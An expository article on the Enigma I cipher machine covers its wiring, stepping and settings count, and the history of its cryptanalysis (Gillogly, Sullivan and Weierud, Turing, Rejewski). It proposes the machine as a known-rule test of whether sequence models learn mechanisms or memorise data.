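# Using the Enigma machine to test whether a sequence model has learned a rule or memorised its data

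## The question and how the Enigma works

The Enigma is an electromechanical cipher machine that the German armed forces used to encipher radio messages before and during the Second World War. When the operator pressed a key, a lamp lit up behind a different letter, which a second person wrote down. The engineer Arthur Scherbius applied for the founding patent in February 1918, and the German army put the finished plugboard model, the Enigma I, into service on 1 June 1930 (Ostwald, 2023, *Cryptographic design flaws of early Enigma*). The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out its secret wiring in 1932, largely from intercepted messages. The wiring is now public, and a short program can reproduce an Enigma I's output exactly at any setting.

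The Enigma can also be used to test what a sequence model has learned. A sequence model is a trained program that reads a series of symbols and predicts others, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Researchers can train one on Enigma messages, as *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) did, and then examine what it has learned. If its predictions are good, it may have learned how the machine works, or it may have found a shortcut to the same answers. With most data nobody can tell which, because the true rule is unknown, but the Enigma's rule is known.

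### Three ways to predict well

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models merely memorise "a collection of surface statistics" or rely on internal representations of the process that generates the text. They tested this on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Later work has kept this form of the question, but their wording covers two different shortcuts that are useful to distinguish.

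*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of addition on a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4. A learner sees three sums with their answers, none of which is 2 + 4. A lookup table, which stores separate cases with no rule connecting them, can answer all three correctly, and so can a learner that has the rule, so the training sums can't distinguish the two. The table has no answer for 2 + 4, but the learner with the rule counts round the clock and gets 1.

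Surface statistics are a different shortcut: regularities in the symbols that improve predictions without stored cases or the rule. For example, the Enigma never lights the lamp for the letter the operator pressed. A model that has learned only this can rule out one of the 26 letters, so its guesses will be right once in 25 tries instead of once in 26. When the task is to turn ciphertext (the enciphered message) back into plaintext (the original), a model can also use the common letters and words of German to produce plausible text without having learned how the cipher works.

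With an Enigma's rotors, rings and cables fixed, a model must predict which lamp lights from the start position, the place in the message and the key pressed. A model that has learned the mechanism, the compact rule behind the data, predicts the right lamp even for start positions that were not in its training data. A lookup table has entries such as "start AAA, first letter A, lamp B" and has no answer for any other input. A model that has learned surface statistics does slightly better than chance on all inputs and never improves on that.

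Real networks need not fall cleanly into one of these. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree, with pure memorisation at one end and a compact, widely reliable internal model at the other. Freeborn measures this by compression and, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, counts a pattern as real when some finite description of it is shorter than listing the data and supports predictions well above chance. The Enigma clearly meets this standard. The wiring of three rotors and a reflector, plus two letters that govern the stepping, comes to 106 letters, and a few lines of instructions say how to use them. A table of what the same machine does over one full cycle of its rotors needs 219,700 letter pairs. That is not very many for a modern network, so it could plausibly memorise the table instead of learning the rule.

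Knowing the type of network also does not tell us whether it has learned a rule or memorised its data, because the same architecture can do both. Freeborn cites a well-known 2017 experiment in which networks fitted completely random labels without error, and the same networks generalised well when the labels were real.

### Why a known answer helps

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, that people who build neural networks "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers know the training procedure, but they have to find out afterwards what the network computes. A good test score doesn't settle this, because several different computations could produce it.

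An easy test can make a model seem much better at following rules than it is. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess games and checked whether they ever played an illegal move. They chose chess because its rules are simple and completely explicit, so a program can check whether any move is legal. All 24 models played illegal moves. One model, trained on ten million random games, did so in 17% of games when its opponent always chose the legal move that the model itself rated most likely. It did so in 67% of games against an opponent that played random legal moves, and in 97% against an adversary that chose legal moves to provoke an error.

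*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) proves that, for systems with finitely many states, a model has recovered the system if and only if its next-symbol predictions are exactly right. An Enigma at a fixed setting has finitely many states. But evaluators see only a sample, and the theorem does not apply when the model scores 99% on it.

Performance can still rule out some explanations. *Representation in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that the Othello network was not a lookup table because it also did well in a condition for which it could not have stored any matching cases. That argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that the network learned the full rule. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested models against known laws, including Newtonian mechanics, by looking at how they extrapolate from a little new information.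 It found that they behaved as if they had developed task-specific heuristics, which can handle cases the model hasn't stored without amounting to the law.

In messier settings, researchers cannot tell which regularity a model has learned. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) argues that earlier studies of board games, maps and graphs used tasks too complicated to show which feature of the data produced the structure inside the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking methods for looking inside models on networks whose true explanation is known, such as those researchers make by compiling a small program directly into the weights. The Enigma differs from these networks because researchers know how the data is produced but still have to explain the network that learns from it.

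Using the correct rule to process a model's output can also make the model appear to have learned that rule. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this with addition on a 113-hour clock. It tests a lookup table built from 3,830 training sums on the 8,939 sums that were left out. The table got 79 right, all through the rule for breaking ties. It then scored 100% after a filter replaced each output with the average over all pairs having the same sum, because the filter itself did the addition. Anyone who uses the Enigma's known wiring to score or clean up a model's output runs the same risk.

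### The parts of the machine

This section describes the Enigma I with three rotors and reflector B, the standard one during the war. Most of the detail comes from Crypto Museum's *Enigma explained*. For each letter, current passes through the following parts in this order.

The plugboard is a panel on the front with 26 sockets. A cable between two sockets swaps those two letters, and a letter without a cable goes through unchanged. If a cable connects B and K, pressing B sends the current in as if the operator had pressed K.

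The current next passes through three rotors, from right to left, and each one changes the letter. A rotor is a disc with 26 contacts on each face and 26 wires inside that join them in a scrambled order. While it stands still, it performs a plain substitution, the kind of cipher found in puzzle books. When it turns, its wires turn with it but the keys and lamps stay where they are, so the same key feeds a different wire.

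The reflector sits to the left of the rotors and has contacts on one face only, joined in pairs by 13 wires. It sends the current back through the left, middle and right rotors by a different route, through the plugboard a second time, and on to a lamp. Willi Korn, Scherbius's colleague, wanted the reflector because it made a switch between enciphering and deciphering unnecessary, and because he thought the second trip through the rotors would scramble the letters further. Ostwald explains that he was wrong about the extra scrambling, because the machine still applies a single alphabet at any one moment, and three rotors have the same number of positions with or without a reflector.

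Each rotor also carries a ring marked with the alphabet, and one letter shows through a window in the lid. The operator can turn the ring relative to the wiring inside and lock it in a position called the ring setting. The notch that makes the neighbouring rotor move is part of the ring, so the neighbour always moves at the same window letter, but the position of the wiring behind that letter depends on the ring setting.

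The wirings below come from Crypto Museum's *Enigma wiring*. Each string lists the letters that A, B, C and so on become when current travels from right to left with the ring at A. The turnover letter is the one in the window just before the keypress that moves the next rotor.

| Part | A to Z become | Turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor I | EKMFLGDQVZNTOWYHXUSPAIBRCJ | Q |
| Rotor II | AJDKSIRUXBLHWTMCQGZNPYFVOE | E |
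| Rotor III | BDFHJLCPRTXVZNYEIWGAKMUSQO | V |
| Reflector B | YRUHQSLDPXNGOKMIEBFZCWVJAT | none |

### The substitution as a formula

Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and do all arithmetic modulo 26, so that Z plus one is A. Let σ be a rotor's wiring with the ring at A, p the letter in its window and r its ring setting. The rotor then turns letter x into

σ(x + p − r) − (p − r).

The formula shifts a letter forward by the amount the wiring has turned, replaces it with the letter at the other end of the wire, and shifts the result back by the same amount. The settings p and r appear only as the difference p − r.

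Write R, M and L for the right, middle and left rotors in their current positions, U for the reflector and P for the plugboard. A superscript −1 means going through a rotor backwards. The textbook chapter *Enigma* gives the whole substitution, which one reads from right to left, as

E = P R⁻¹ M⁻¹ L⁻¹ U L M R P.

Two properties follow for every setting, and each has a one-line proof. Let S = L M R P be the inward trip. The plugboard swaps letters in pairs, so it is its own inverse. The outward trip is therefore S⁻¹, and the formula simplifies to E = S⁻¹ U S.

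Applying E twice gives S⁻¹ U S S⁻¹ U S. The S and S⁻¹ in the middle cancel, leaving S⁻¹ U U S. The reflector joins letters in pairs, so applying U twice changes nothing. That leaves S⁻¹ S, which also cancels. So if A encrypts to B, then B encrypts to A when the machine is in the same position. The receiving operator can therefore set up an identical machine, type the ciphertext and read off the plaintext.

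Suppose some letter x enciphered to itself. Then U would have to send S(x) to S(x), which would require a wire in the reflector joining a contact to itself. The reflector has no such wire, so no letter enciphers to itself.

E is an involution without fixed points, meaning that it sorts the alphabet into 13 pairs and swaps the letters within each. Every alphabet an Enigma can produce is therefore one of the 7,905,853,580,625 ways to pair off 26 letters, a tiny fraction of the about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to scramble them freely. A model can learn that letters are swapped in pairs without learning any of the wiring, which is one reason why obeying this rule would be weak evidence that it had learned the machine.

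### One letter, step by step

The machine has rotors I, II and III from left to right, reflector B and an empty plugboard. All rings are set to A, and the windows show AAA. The operator presses A.

The right rotor turns one place before any current flows, so the windows show AAB. This shifts its wiring forward one place, so the formula adds one to the letter's number when the current enters the rotor and subtracts one when it leaves.

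| Part | What happens | Letter now |
|---|---|---|
| Key | the operator presses A | A |
| Rotor III | A shifts to B, wire goes to D, shift back | C |
| Rotor II | C goes to D | D |
| Rotor I | D goes to F | F |
| Reflector B | F goes to S | S |
| Rotor I, backwards | S comes from S | S |
| Rotor II, backwards | S comes from E | E |
| Rotor III, backwards | E shifts to F, wire comes from C, shift back | B |

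Lamp B lights. Pressing A four more times lights D, Z, G and O. The only change each time is that the right rotor moves forward one position.

With one cable added between B and K, a typed A still enters the rotors as before because A has no cable. The current comes back out of the rotors at B, the plugboard turns B into K, and the K lamp lights. Pressing K at the same rotor state (the positions of all three rotors while one letter goes through) would light A.

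The rotor must turn before the letter is computed. Ostwald prints the alphabet for these same parts with the rotors actually standing at AAA, which turns A into U. A program that computes the letter before turning the rotor will therefore give U for the first letter and stay one rotor state behind from then on.

### Stepping and the double step

The right rotor moves with every keypress. When it moves past its turnover letter (V for rotor III), the middle rotor moves too. When the middle rotor moves past its own (E for rotor II), the left rotor moves too. Most short descriptions cover only this part of the stepping, which resembles a car's mileage counter.

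But the middle rotor sometimes moves on two keypresses in a row. Spring-loaded levers called pawls push the rotors round, and a pawl can catch a rotor only when the notch on the ring to that rotor's right lets it drop into place. As the pawl that drives the left rotor moves forward, it also pushes against the middle rotor's notch and moves that rotor too. With rotors I, II and III, the letters in the windows go from ADV to AEW and then to BFX. The middle rotor moves from D to E because the right rotor has passed V. On the next keypress it moves from E to F, together with the left rotor. Hamer, in *Enigma* (1997), laid out the sequence of mechanical events behind this double step, which had often been mentioned but, Hamer found, seldom described in detail.

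The double step shortens the machine's period, which is the number of keypresses before the rotors return to their starting positions. The middle rotor makes 26 moves in a full turn. The right rotor causes 25 of them, one every 26 keypresses, and the double step causes the other. A full turn therefore takes 25 × 26 = 650 keypresses instead of 676. The left rotor moves once in each turn of the middle rotor and needs 26 moves to complete its own, so the period is 26 × 650 = 16,900 keypresses.

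Regulations capped messages at about 250 letters, so no operator ever got that far. Ostwald puts a typical message at 80 to 125 letters and calculates that the left rotor moved in only about 12% to 19% of such messages. The lecture notes *The Enigma* say the ciphertext consists essentially of 26-letter stretches in which only the right rotor moves. If a model were trained on realistic messages, the middle rotor would move several times in each one, but the left rotor would move in perhaps one out of six.

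### Counting the settings

In *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, a US National Security Agency booklet, Miller (2019) counts the possible settings a codebreaker faced each day if they already knew the wiring of the rotors and the reflector.

- From December 1938 the army chose three rotors from a box of five and put them in some order: 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways.
- Each of the three can start at any of 26 letters: 26³ = 17,576 start positions.
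- Two ring settings count, those of the right and middle rotors: 26² = 676. There is no rotor to the left of the left one for its notch to move.
- Ten cables fit the plugboard in 26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) = 150,738,274,937,250 ways. The divisors remove the orderings that make no difference: the six letters without a cable, the ten cables among themselves, and the two ends of each cable.

The product is 107,458,687,327,250,619,360,000, or about 1.07 × 10²³. (Eleven cables would have given more plugboards than ten, and thirteen far fewer.)

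Most of that number comes from the plugboard, and its size is a poor guide to how hard the machine is to break or to learn. The plugboard stays fixed during a message, and in the formula it only renames the letters that enter and leave the rotors. Ostwald calls the plugboard and ring settings little more than "illusory complications" and regards only the rotor order and the start position as cryptographically strong. With five rotors to choose from, those two settings give 60 × 17,576 combinations, about a million.

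No table could hold all 10²³ settings, so a model that did well on settings drawn freely from the full set could not be relying on one. But if all the training data share a single day's rotors, rings and cables, the table needs only the 219,700 pairs mentioned earlier, which is feasible.

### What the records leave open

The Enigma I, the model used here, is documented in all the detail a simulation needs. Crypto Museum lists the wiring and turnover letters of all five army rotors and the wiring of reflectors A, B and C. Records of some other Enigma models are incomplete. The wiring is unknown for the early printing Enigmas, which typed their output instead of lighting lamps, for the Enigma A of 1924, of which no example has been found, and for the Enigma C. A few later machines survive with rotors missing.

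The Enigma I has a period of 16,900 keypresses and 16,926 distinct start positions, and published sources sometimes mix up the two numbers. Crypto Museum gives the period as 16,926. Ostwald once gave the number of distinct start positions as 16,900, and corrected it to 16,926 in 2024 after Suzanne Carter, who works with Bletchley Park, spotted the error. The rotors can be set in 17,576 ways, but some of these start positions behave the same. With rotors I, II and III again, and the windows set to AEA, the middle rotor is at its turnover letter, so the first keypress moves all three rotors, to BFB. From BFA, the first keypress moves only the right rotor, also to BFB, and from then on the two machines are in the same state. There are 650 such duplicates, which leaves 17,576 − 650 = 16,926 distinct start positions.

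Any test based on the Enigma has to allow for cases like this one, in which several descriptions fit the same behaviour and no set of messages can distinguish between them.

The left ring gives the simplest example of different settings that produce the same output. Turning the ring three places and setting the window three letters further on leaves p − r unchanged, so every letter the machine produces stays the same. Miller therefore divides out this factor of 26. The four-rotor naval Enigma gives another example. With its extra rotor in one particular position, that rotor and the thin reflector together have the same effect as the ordinary reflector of a three-rotor machine, so a description with four rotors and one with three are equally true of the output. The navy relied on this to exchange messages with the other services.

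Different wirings can also produce the same encryption. If all the wire ends on the left face of the right rotor move round by one contact, and the wire ends they touch on the right face of the middle rotor move with them, every wire still meets its old partner, even as the rotors turn. The same change can be made between the middle and left rotors, and between the left rotor and the reflector. Each of these three changes can be made in 26 ways, so 17,576 wiring tables describe the machine equally well, as long as each rotor stays in its slot. Messages enciphered with the rotors in other orders would rule out most of the tables that differ from the real wiring, because the same rotor would then have to fit different neighbours.

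In a short message, the right rotor may be the only one that moves. Everything to its left then works as one fixed pairing of the 26 letters, M⁻¹ L⁻¹ U L M in the notation above. A model trained only on such stretches could represent that pairing as a single unit, without a separate middle rotor, left rotor or reflector, and be just as accurate on them. It would be odd to mark it wrong for lacking parts that its data could not reveal. Likewise, a model can fully capture how the rotors scramble letters by tracking only p − r, without tracking the window letter and the ring setting separately. The window letter on its own matters only for the turnovers.

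The right rotor's ring setting does matter, though, and some settings that look equivalent differ slightly. For example, one machine might have its right ring at A and start at AAA, while another has its right ring at B and starts at AAB. The right rotor's wiring begins in the same place in both, but the second machine's notch comes round one keypress earlier. Their rotor states match for the first 20 letters, and in the first 100 they differ only at letters 21, 47, 73, 99 and 100. No test could therefore tell the two settings apart on 20-letter messages, and on 100-letter messages only those five letters could reveal a difference.

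## How codebreakers tell language from chance

A codebreaker who has only the ciphertext can pick a setting, decipher the message with it and examine the result. The right setting gives German, and a wrong one gives nearly random letters. Nobody can read 10²³ outputs, so a program has to score them. With so many wrong settings, some will score well by chance, so a score means little until the codebreaker knows how high a score chance alone would produce.

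### The index of coincidence

The American cryptologist William Friedman introduced the index of coincidence in 1920. It is the probability that two letters drawn at random from a text are the same. If the text has N letters and the i-th letter of the alphabet occurs fᵢ times, then

IC = Σ fᵢ(fᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

In random text, two letters picked at random match one time in 26, so the index of coincidence is about 0.038. Matches are more common in any language because it uses some letters far more than others. Ordinary German has an index of 0.07 to 0.08. Ostwald and Weierud (2017), in *Modern Breaking of Enigma Ciphertexts*, put it at 0.076 but give an average of 0.061 for German army messages. Army operators wrote X for full stops and Q for CH, which probably evens out the letter counts a little.

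Crypto Cellar's *Hillclimbing the Enigma Machine* gives the letter counts of a 202-letter ciphertext, from 15 Ks down to 2 Ns. In the formula for the index of coincidence, these counts give a numerator of 1,542 and a denominator of 40,602. The result is 0.038, the same as for random letters.

Renaming the letters consistently, say by writing Q for every E, leaves the index unchanged, because it depends only on the letter counts. The index can therefore detect German under a simple substitution, where a search for German words would find nothing. This helps with the Enigma because renaming letters is part of what the plugboard does.

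### Finding the rotors with an empty plugboard

In *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis of Enigma*, Gillogly (1995) used the index of coincidence to search for the rotor settings before knowing anything about the plugboard. Ostwald and Weierud describe the attack in three stages.

1. Decipher the message with every rotor order and every start position, 1,054,560 combinations in all, with the rings at A and no cables in the plugboard. Rank the outputs by their index of coincidence.
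2. Take some of the best candidates and try all 676 settings of the middle and right rings on each.
3. Look for the cables one at a time, keeping those that improve the score. At this stage Gillogly switched from the index to counts of common three-letter groups.

The first stage can work with no cables in place because the ten cables used for encryption leave six letters unconnected. When one of those six appears in the ciphertext, it enters the rotors correctly and comes out either as the right plaintext letter or as that letter's cable partner. With the rotors set correctly, 6/26 or about 23% of the output is German with some of its letters renamed, and most of the rest is noise. Two randomly drawn letters both fall in the German part only about 5% of the time, so the index rises by only about 5% of the gap between random text and German, from 0.0385 to 0.0401.

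To identify the correct setting, that small rise has to exceed the highest score among a million wrong settings. In random text of N letters, the index has a standard deviation of about 0.27/N, and the highest of a million samples should be about seven standard deviations above the average. The table compares this highest chance score with the correct setting's score for some message lengths. Both are calculated estimates, not Gillogly's measurements, and they assume an index of 0.07 for the language and correct ring settings.

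| Message | Cables | Right setting | Best of a million wrong settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 letters | 10 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 300 letters | 6 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| 1,463 letters | 10 | 0.0401 | 0.0398 |

The estimates fit the results well. Gillogly's method worked on messages of about 300 letters with up to six cables, and its only success with ten cables was on a message of 1,463 letters. Even on that message, the right setting should score only 0.0003 higher than the best-scoring wrong one, and wrong ring settings would lower its score further. With scores this close, it makes sense to carry several candidates forward instead of trusting the top one.

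The problem is much easier without the plugboard. The hobbyist write-up *Cracking Enigma in 2025* (2025) repeated only the rotor stage, on a simplified simulator with no ring settings, and found the rotors, their order and their start positions with little trouble.

### Climbing to the plugboard

Gillogly's third stage uses hill climbing, a search that makes one small change at a time and keeps it if the score goes up. A program connects A to B, deciphers the message again and compares the scores. If the score hasn't improved, it removes the cable and tries A to C, and so on through all 325 pairs of letters. When a pair includes a letter that already has a cable, the program also tries the other ways of connecting the letters involved. One pass takes about 600 trial decipherments, whereas testing every possible plugboard would take 150 trillion.

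Hill climbing works on the plugboard because a partly correct plugboard gives partly correct text. It doesn't work on the rotors, because even a slightly wrong rotor setting turns the whole message into noise.

Sullivan and Weierud (2005), in *Breaking German Army Ciphers*, wanted to read genuine army messages, which were enciphered with ten plugboard cables and had at most about 250 letters. With so few letters, the index of coincidence can't identify the correct rotors when the message is decrypted with an empty plugboard. They therefore ran a separate hill climb at each of 27,418,560 rotor settings, which cover every rotor order, start position and setting of the right-hand ring.

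Their program used the index of coincidence to find the first few cables, then switched to trigrams, groups of three adjacent letters. It scored the output by adding the logarithms of each trigram's frequency in known plaintext. Trigrams detect German much better than single letters do, but they are useless at the start, because with an empty plugboard only about 10% of the letters are right and three right letters in a row are very rare. Another 19% are consistently replaced by other letters, and the index can detect those too. Ostwald and Weierud found that "the rest is easy" once four cables are right.

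The frequency table has to match the German used in the messages. The most common trigrams in one sample of ordinary German were SCH, DIE and NDE. In Enigma messages they were EIN, INS and FUE, because operators spelled out numbers and wrote Ü as UE. Sullivan and Weierud had much more success after replacing their table of ordinary German with one built from about 40 deciphered Enigma messages.

Crypto Cellar follows one message through the process. With the rotors set correctly and no cables plugged in, the output begins EJWNZ YHJWH MAZHJ JNDSK ESQMJ. Only one of these 25 letters is correct, and the index is 0.0385, no better than chance. The first pass raises the index to 0.0502, and the text now begins AOWND IVXKI NEZIR ENUNP ENEFE, with 11 letters correct. The second pass, which uses trigrams, gives FUERD IVXKD RXEIN EVORD EREFE, the start of a request for a front spring for the divisional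 commander's vehicle.

In March 2003, Sullivan and Weierud broke their first army message, sent by an SS division on 13 July 1941. They later re-ran the climb at the correct rotor setting and recorded each step. They found seven of the ten cables with the index in the first pass and the other three with trigrams, the last at the 892nd trial. Those three included the cable on E, the most common letter in German.

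### Which messages resisted

In 2005 Sullivan and Weierud counted 789 enciphered message parts from 1941 and 1945 and listed 12 as unbroken. They had not yet tried 50 others, from July 1941. Five of the 12 came from a different radio network, whose machines they suspected had differently wired rotors. All messages on one key shared that day's rotors, rings and cables, so breaking one usually made the rest readable, and the program did not have to break each one separately. The early program broke 20% to 50% of single messages of suitable length. A version with three passes, first using the index, then pairs of letters, then trigrams, raised this to about 75%.

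On 27 July 2026, Crypto Cellar's *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* included one message with only 20 letters of ciphertext. It also listed the 82-letter message MVUEH, with a note that the attempt to break it had failed.

Most of the difficult messages are short. Ostwald and Weierud describe one of 69 letters whose plaintext has an index of 0.049, because a place name and a signature made its letter counts unusually even. The highest index in a million samples of random text of that length would be about 0.066, so many wrong settings would look more like German than the real message does. Difficulty also depends on the index. A 48-letter message with an index of 0.069 was fairly easy to break, while a 76-letter one with an index of 0.0495 was extremely hard.

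They concluded that no statistical test can reliably find the first few cables of a short message. Instead, at every rotor setting, their improved program starts a separate climb from each possible cable on E, N, R, X, S or I, and one more from an empty plugboard, making 136 starts per setting. It broke a 72-letter message, the only one known from its day, in less than five days on a desktop computer. The shortest genuine message it could break had 32 letters, but that was a test in which they already knew the key.

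Garbles, the letters that operators mistyped or misheard in Morse code, make the problem worse. About a third of the messages had at most two garbles, but in many others 5% to 20% of the letters were wrong. A wrong letter spoils every group that contains it, so six-letter groups, which are excellent for recognising clean text, fail on text with this many errors. Trigrams, or three-letter groups, turned out to be the best compromise.

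A turn of the left rotor can also prevent codebreakers from reading a message. One 177-letter message stayed unbroken until Ostwald and Weierud split it in two and attacked the halves separately. The left rotor had moved at letter 81, so a setting that was right for the first half gave nonsense for the second.

### Weights of evidence

The mathematician Alan Turing worked on the naval Enigma at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. He needed a way to say how strongly a coincidence supported a guess, and not just whether it did. His weight of evidence compares how probable an observation is if the guess is right with how probable it is if the guess is wrong:

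weight = 10 × log₁₀ [P(observation if right) / P(observation if wrong)].

The unit is the deciban. Ten decibans multiply the odds on the guess by 10, and twenty multiply them by 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, clerks could add the weights of separate observations instead of multiplying probabilities.

Suppose the codebreakers write one ciphertext above another and guess that the two machines were in the same rotor state at each aligned pair of letters. If the guess is right, equal plaintext letters produced equal ciphertext letters, so the two rows match as often as two pieces of German do, at a rate of about 0.07. If the guess is wrong, they match at a rate of 1/26, or about 0.04.

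Each match then adds 10 × log₁₀(0.07 × 26), or 2.60 decibans. Each mismatch subtracts 0.145 decibans, because mismatches are slightly more common when the guess is wrong. With 20 matches in 200 pairs, the total is 20 × 2.60 − 180 × 0.145, or about 26 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 390. With 14 matches, the average for a correct guess, the total is only about 9.5 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 9.

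Whether 26 decibans is enough depends on how many alignments were possible. If the codebreakers had only a few to choose from, 26 decibans would make their guess almost certain. If they had picked it from 17,576 equally likely alignments, the guess would have started at about −42 decibans, and adding 26 would still leave odds of about 45 to 1 against it.

The trigram score is also a sum of logarithms, but unlike a full weight of evidence, it doesn't subtract the logarithm of each trigram's frequency in random text (1/17,576). That correction is the same for every output of the same length, so omitting it doesn't change which setting ranks first. Without it, though, the score alone isn't enough to judge whether the top setting is likely to be right.

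### When a message is too short

A very short ciphertext has several readable decipherments, and testing them for language cannot show which is correct. The unicity distance is the ciphertext length below which a codebreaker should expect false solutions. Claude Shannon estimated it by dividing the number of bits needed to specify a key, H, by the language's redundancy per letter, D.

A random letter carries log₂ 26 bits, or about 4.7. Ostwald and Weierud put the redundancy of the army messages at 3.1 bits per letter, which leaves about 1.6 bits of content. A wrong key therefore has roughly a 2^(−3.1N) chance of producing plausible German from N letters, and for a key of H bits the expected number of false solutions is 2^(H − 3.1N).

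To calculate H, they multiply the 150 trillion plugboards by 26,364,000 rotor and ring settings, leaving out the middle ring because the left rotor seldom moves in a short message. This gives about 72 bits, which divided by 3.1 is about 23 letters. The full count of 1.07 × 10²³ settings gives 25. The formula predicts about a thousand false solutions at 20 letters and less than a millionth of one at 30.

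In *Modeling ENIGMA with Integer Linear Programming*, Knight gives an example of what can happen below this length. He used a general-purpose solver to look for a ten-cable setting that turns KEVINKNIGHT into another eleven-letter name he had chosen in advance. The solver found one, then another with slightly different cables, and then a third with a different rotor order and reflector. Dividing the number of settings Knight allowed by the 26¹¹ possible outputs suggests that millions would work. Someone who deciphered those eleven letters into a readable name would therefore have learned almost nothing about the key.

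Shannon's formula assumes a reader who knows everything about the language. A program that knows only letter frequencies uses perhaps half a bit of redundancy per letter, so the formula says it needs a message of about 150 letters. A program that uses trigrams does better but still falls well short of a human reader. In one 27-letter message, Ostwald and Weierud's program found the true text, "Wo Roem Eins Berta Staffel Frage", and then replaced it with a false solution that had a higher trigram score. They suggest a final check for words that the army used often, such as Eins and Frage.

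### Cribs

A crib is a guessed piece of plaintext. In *Single-wheel processes. (Unsteckered Enigma)*, part of his wartime treatise, Turing takes a message beginning FKSJTTQNYLBSCKVKX and supposes that its plaintext starts with DANZIGVON, "Danzig from". For a machine without a plugboard, he could then choose a rotor for the right-hand slot and test its 26 positions against the guess.

Enigma never enciphers a letter to itself, so a crib can't be in any position where one of its letters lines up with the same letter in the ciphertext. At a wrong position, each letter avoids such a match with probability 25/26, so a 14-letter crib avoids all of them with probability (25/26)¹⁴, or about 58%. The absence of a match therefore adds only about 2.4 decibans of evidence that the position is right.

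Sullivan and Weierud's hill climb failed to break the messages of 25 August 1941, so they tried a crib, which is a guess at part of the plaintext. Eleven other messages that month contained XROEMEINSBERTA, the signature of a supply officer. Sullivan and Weierud placed it at the ends of two messages and looked for clashes, where a letter of the crib lines up with the same letter in the ciphertext. A clash rules out a placement because Enigma never enciphers a letter as itself. They found none in either message, which would happen by chance about one time in three.

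For a stronger test, the codebreakers used the Bombe, an electromechanical machine that Turing and Gordon Welchman designed at Bletchley Park during the war. It searched for rotor settings consistent with a crib, using loops in the letter pairs. The textbook chapter *Enigma* gives an example in which the crib pairs E with M at letter 7, M with A at letter 9 and A with E at letter 14. At the right rotor setting, the letter connected to E on the plugboard must return to itself after passing through the rotors at those three positions, however the other cables are connected.

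A wrong setting can pass this test by luck. Each of the 26 possible partners for E has about a 1 in 26 chance of passing, so on average one passes. Each further loop through E cuts the number that pass by a factor of about 26, so a crib with several loops leaves few settings to check.

The crib of 25 August had no loops. A software version of the Bombe produced 3,600 candidates, and Sullivan and Weierud ran a short hill climb on each until they found the key. The search is far quicker with a strong crib. The message of 13 July contains SIEGFRIEDSIEGFRIED, which spells out the letters SS, and a simulated Bombe given those 18 letters finds all ten plugboard cables within seconds.

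The rule against self-matches can even reveal a message that contains no language. As *Cryptanalysis of Enigma* recounts, the British codebreaker Mavis Lever noticed that several Italian ciphertexts had no L. She realised that the operators had sent test messages by pressing L over and over. A random 200-letter text has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of containing no L.

### Confirming the key

A high score on any of these language tests shows only that a text looks like German. When a program tries different Enigma settings on a ciphertext, a high score is evidence that it has found the key, because wrong settings produce text that looks like random letters. A high score does not show that a language model has deciphered the message, because the model can write fluent German without using the ciphertext. Its invented text might easily score higher than the true plaintext of a garbled message,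 in which one letter in six can be wrong.

The key therefore needs a check that does not depend on how the text reads. Sullivan and Weierud used the message headers. On 17 August 1941 an operator began a message with BIU AVL, meaning he had set his rotors to BIU and enciphered his secret start position as AVL. Only three ring settings fitted both this header and the rotor positions found by the hill climb, and trial decipherment identified the right one.

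The recovered rotors, rings and cables should also decipher the other messages sent on that key the same day. A wrong key is much less likely to pass this test, because almost nothing is left to adjust. If only the start position of a second message is unknown, there are 17,576 possibilities, or 14.1 bits. Dividing by 3.1 bits of redundancy per letter gives a unicity distance of about five letters.

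## How Rejewski recovered the wiring from messages

In the autumn of 1932 the Polish Cipher Bureau gave Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician, some of the German army's Enigma messages. The Bureau had been intercepting them since 1928 and had read none. According to *The Origins of the Enigma* (Kozaczuk, 1996), Rejewski had mastered the machine by the first days of January 1933. He had never seen a military Enigma and had to infer its wiring from its output, which is also the task of a sequence model trained on Enigma messages.

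He did not have to start from the messages alone. Tuma (2003), in *Permutation Groups and the Solution of German Enigma Cipher*, lists what he had in December 1932:

- a commercial Enigma, which the Bureau had bought legally and which had no plugboard and different wiring
- the German army's operating manual
- the daily keys for September and October 1932, giving each day's rotor order, rings, start position and plugboard cables
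- many intercepted messages from those two months and others

French intelligence supplied the manual and the keys. At that time the army's machine had only three rotors, whose order changed once a quarter, and six plugboard cables.

### The doubled indicator

If every operator had started at the same rotor positions, the first letters of all the day's messages would have formed one simple substitution, the second letters another, and so on. Each operator therefore chose his own three-letter start position, called the message key. To send it to the receiver, he set the rotors to the start position in the daily key, typed the message key twice because radio reception was often poor, and put the resulting six letters at the head of the message. In Tuma's example, HTS HTS becomes NEV GWY.

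The machine applies six alphabets to these letters, E₁ to E₆. They were the same for all of a day's messages, and Rejewski knew none of them. N and G both stand for H. Because an Enigma alphabet swaps letters in pairs, E₁ turns N back into H, and E₄ turns H into G. So E₁ followed by E₄ turns N into G, and an interceptor can see this without knowing the H. This product is written E₄E₁, read from right to left as before. The other letters of the indicator give entries in E₅E₂ and E₆E₃.

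Enough messages from one day fill in all three products. Cash, in *Permutations and Enigma*, puts the number at about 50. Rejewski himself gave about 60 in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* and about 80 in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (1980). For one busy day, Tuma prints 64 indicators that give

E₄E₁ = (A)(S)(BC)(RW)(DVPFKXGZYO)(EIJMUNQLHT)

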